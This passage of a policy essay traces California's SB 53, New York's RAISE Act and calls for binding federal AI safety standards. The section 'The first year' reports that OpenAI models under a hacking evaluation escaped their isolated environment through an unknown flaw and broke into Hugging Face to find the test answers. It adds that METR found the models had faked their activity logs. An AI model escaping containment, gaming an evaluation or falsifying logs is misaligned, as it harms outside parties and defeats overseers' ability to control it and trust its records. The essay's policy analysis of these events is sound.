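OpenAI did not campaign against SB 53 as openly as the industry had fought SB 1047. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), its letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer called this a free pass. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that the company simply wanted fewer bills. The final law includes a much narrower version. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but only if they are at least as strict.

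The letter is relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's subpoena to Encode that year. OpenAI said it was looking for ties to Musk and other competitors, and Encode denied that Musk funded it. Jason Kwon's claim that the company had not opposed SB 53 is true only if asking for a way around a bill doesn't count as opposing it. The Midas Project, which received a similar demand, was also a registered supporter of the bill. Critics therefore have grounds to doubt OpenAI's explanation, though Encode's brief in the Musk case gave the company some reason to ask.

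### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the environment to the outside, then moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. According to OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

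OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED added that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is open to argument, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. METR later found that the models had also faked parts of their activity logs, but that would have been reportable only if the state concluded that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

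The July 2025 draft might well have covered the attack, because it made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property. Legislators removed those words in the late amendments.

After the incident, Nathan Calvin of Encode expressed the clearest regret of any sponsor about the veto of SB 1047. He told Mission Local that if the bill had passed, "we could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits". SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, though an auditor might not have found the flaw either. As it was, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only on terms that OpenAI accepted. They covered 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had proposed the audits in SB 53, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying"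 with the law.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) gave a longer assessment in November in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. They called SB 53 "a critical first step" and noted that New York and Illinois had already adopted similar frameworks. They also wrote that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, the two areas that the late amendments had weakened most. Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's working group, was a co-author.

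By then OpenAI had changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It later supported state bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

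Early in 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. But they began to return under Newsom, who in September signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to undergo audits.

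On 18 September Newsom went further with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to Moses, it gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how California might require independent verification, place auditors inside companies, expand incident reporting and provide for a "kill switch" to shut models down. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" on 18 November, but the order called only for recommendations and did not itself bind developers. Moses surveyed California's laws the day before the announcement, when SB 53 was still the only one that imposed safety duties on developers.

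## The RAISE Act and the call for binding federal standards

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. As passed, the RAISE Act banned the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm, a rule that the sponsors of SB 1047 had lost. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only if the legislature then replaced most of its text with that of SB 53.

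### What the groups did for the bill

There is little public evidence of which advocacy groups worked on the RAISE Act, partly because New York does not list a bill's outside sponsors as California does. The clearest evidence concerns Encode. When the bill passed, Encode's vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, praised the legislature for "proactively safeguarding New Yorkers from AI harms", according to Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Billen argued that lawmakers had waited too long on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Andrews calls Billen a proponent of the bill, which does not establish whether Encode helped to draft it or lobbied for it. There is no comparable public evidence that the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Economic Security Project Action worked on the bill.

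Allied groups supported the RAISE Act more visibly. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, co-signed a coalition letter in November 2025. In December it organised another letter with ParentsTogether, which more than 150 New York parents signed. Labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also backed the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Transformer cited polling that put support among New Yorkers at 84%, though the rival polls on SB 1047 had shown how much such figures depend on how the questions are worded.

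Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes, made much the same argument for it that Encode made for SB 53. He told Andrews that the bill largely turned companies' voluntary commitments into law and was "holding them to even less than what they promised".

### The text passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

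Before deploying a model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not deploy it. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model for anything other than training, development, evaluation or legal compliance.

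The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike the largest penalties in the final SB 1047, these did not require the violation to have caused harm or an imminent threat. But the bill did not itself provide for damages, so liability under it would not have grown with the size of a disaster.

The version that passed, known as the B print, contains no audit requirement or whistleblower protection. Both appear in the earlier A print published by the New York State Senate, which would have required a yearly independent audit and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), however, lists both as parts of the "original" law that the later rewrite removed.

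MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published the week after the vote, confirms that legislators cut the audit and whistleblower provisions before passage, so Hochul did not remove either one. The audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

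| Provision | Earlier draft (A print) | Passed in June 2025 (B print) | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audits | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
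| Test for the main duties | Spending on training | Spending on training | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main recipient of reports | Homeland security division | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Opponents still found the June text too strict. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, told legislative leaders that developers could not foresee every harm and that the protocols would add "layers of busy work" without clear standards. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the bill would punish developers for criminals' misuse of their tools and that forcing companies to publish documents raised free-speech concerns.

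The June text partly addressed the complaint about criminals. A developer would have been responsible for another person's misuse only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it. The complaint about vagueness was stronger. As with SB 1047, courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and a company that guessed wrong could have faced a $10 million penalty.

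### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the agreed changes as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. MultiState reported that Hochul had done this with about one in seven bills, more than any previous governor.

Hochul sent her proposal to the legislature on 9 December 2025. It replaced the whole RAISE Act with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The proposal removed the release ban. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that it also extended the deadline for most incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for any violation.

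The industry had asked for something close to this. Tech:NYC, a trade group, had said it wanted the bill to look more like California's law. Both Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The same week, Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen the proposal guessed that "the super PAC scared her", according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

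But money came from both sides. Bores had held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. None of this proves what motivated Hochul. She could also draw on SB 53, which another Democratic governor had already signed.

The talks stalled at first because Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer and the legislators would not accept it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the concessions they then won. The 72-hour deadline returned, starting once a developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. Companies would have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas Hochul's draft had asked only how they approached those risks. The state would also get a new office to oversee the law.

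The legislators failed to restore the release ban or the test based on training costs. The lack of a cost test matters for companies that raise billions from investors before they earn much, and for Chinese developers with lower revenues. Under the final law, smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

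Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, about a week after President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications", but the chapter amendment published by the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the whole article that the legislature had passed. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

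The new office is the RAISE Act's most important addition to California's model. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners and pay for its running costs. It can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as details of what happened after an incident. Cooley notes that California did not give its own agency a similar power. The office could therefore make companies disclose more without new legislation, but the text does not clearly let it set minimum safety standards or block a release.

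Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". That is fair on reporting deadlines, repeat penalties and oversight, but RAISE lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. Bores claimed more narrowly that the deal had proved "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

On 15 December, the Tech Oversight Project urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Five days later, it celebrated a "victory over Big Tech" without mentioning the release ban. Encode's praise dates from June, when the bill still contained that ban, so it does not show that Encode was content with the final version.

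Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the closer match with California law. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network, speaking for start-ups, thanked Hochul for the amendments but still worried about a patchwork of state laws.

### When someone steals the weights

Under the June text, a developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt yet. That condition is open to some interpretation. If the company's own tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a theft by an unknown group would almost certainly count. But if a contractor copied the files onto a laptop and the police recovered it unopened, the company could reasonably say that the risk had not increased.

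Under the final RAISE Act, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft unless it "results in death or bodily injury". Without such harm, the theft is not a critical safety incident, and both the 72-hour deadline and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger cover only those incidents. The same is true under SB 53, because California had narrowed its own definition before New York copied it. Once the theft leads to an injury, the developer has 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

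The one exception is that both laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a model that did this to get its own weights out could trigger a report even if no one was injured. If people steal the weights, though, the faster reporting deadline that Gounardes and Bores won back applies only after someone is hurt.

*The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would change this. It keeps California's threshold for catastrophic risk but would make unauthorised access to weights reportable within 72 hours, whether or not any harm followed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. A drawback, according to the post, is that companies might have to report every escape, because the same rule would cover any loss of control over a model and no networked test environment is perfectly secure.

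### The return of binding rules

A month before Hochul's rewrite, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an allied advocacy group that works on federal AI policy, published *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group wrote that California's law lacked a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, minimum standards for those commitments, a way to update the rules quickly, and emergency powers.

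The paper's most far-reaching argument was about standards. It argued that nothing in SB 53 would stop a developer from writing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It also argued that a company could drop a promise by publishing a new version of the document containing it, and that the law would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market.

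Few large developers would publish such a blunt statement, because customers, journalists and courts would read it, but the state could not reject a vaguer one. The paper described RAISE as the better approach because the June text required reasonable protections and banned unreasonably dangerous releases. Hochul's rewrite removed both provisions. The final New York law partly addresses only one of the paper's four complaints, the one about updating, by giving the new office the power to make rules.

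Illinois then addressed verification with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI came to accept independent audits, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists them among the essential elements of a national standard, alongside safety frameworks and incident reports.

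It is unclear whether the groups were involved in the Illinois law, but by then they were working beyond California and New York. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to trace campaigns by Encode and the Secure AI Project in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, all Republican-controlled states.

On 16 September 2026, the groups made their own demand for binding rules in a letter to the US Senate's leaders and members, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security Project Action, the national organisation behind the Californian sponsor, all signed. So did 16 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bores signed as an individual.

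The letter cited several whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight. It asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards, and to require independent audits. It also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, including internally.

The call for binding federal standards goes further in one respect than SB 1047, which let each developer write its own protocol and left courts to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care. With government standards, companies would know in advance what they had to do, which would answer the old complaint about vagueness. Officials would also need to know what adequate safety looks like, and the letter does not describe what the standards should contain, which agency should write them or what the penalties should be.

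Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project had argued for SB 53 on the grounds that disclosure would produce evidence for later rules. The letter also fits that argument, but the evidence did not arrive in the way he had described. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented incident in California's first year under the law, fell outside SB 53's reporting duty.

### One national rule, or a national minimum

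The letter's last demand concerned preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The groups wanted Congress to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. Their opponents want a single national standard that states cannot add to, and many of them want it to impose few requirements.

The argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and offers it across the country, so one state's law can govern everyone. MultiState pointed out that RAISE would create a de facto national standard by covering any model operating in New York. People in other states have no vote on that standard, and if each state adds its own audits, deadlines and forms, companies may assign safety staff to paperwork that makes nobody safer. Supporters of regulation accept part of this argument. Transformer reported that almost everyone in the RAISE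 debate thought a federal standard would be better, and Gounardes defended state action by saying that Congress had not produced one.

So far, the two states' laws differ little. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, found that the differences mattered less than the laws' "overwhelming convergence". Cooley told its clients that one compliance programme could largely serve both states. The American Innovators Network complained on behalf of start-ups, but most of them fall outside these laws because they do not train frontier models.

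The problem could still grow, because Illinois has added audits and New York's new office may add reporting rules. A federal minimum would not prevent this, since states could still add their own requirements. The groups therefore accept some extra cost to companies so that states can act when Congress is slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that states such as California pass hundreds of bills a year and can correct a weak law, while updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree that it needs changing.

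A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed organisations to audit their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In exchange, it would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which later signed the September letter, told Roll Call that he welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified overriding the states.

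Neither California nor New York requires audits, which the draft would introduce nationwide. But the auditors would check whether companies had met the transparency requirements, not whether they had met a safety standard set by the government.
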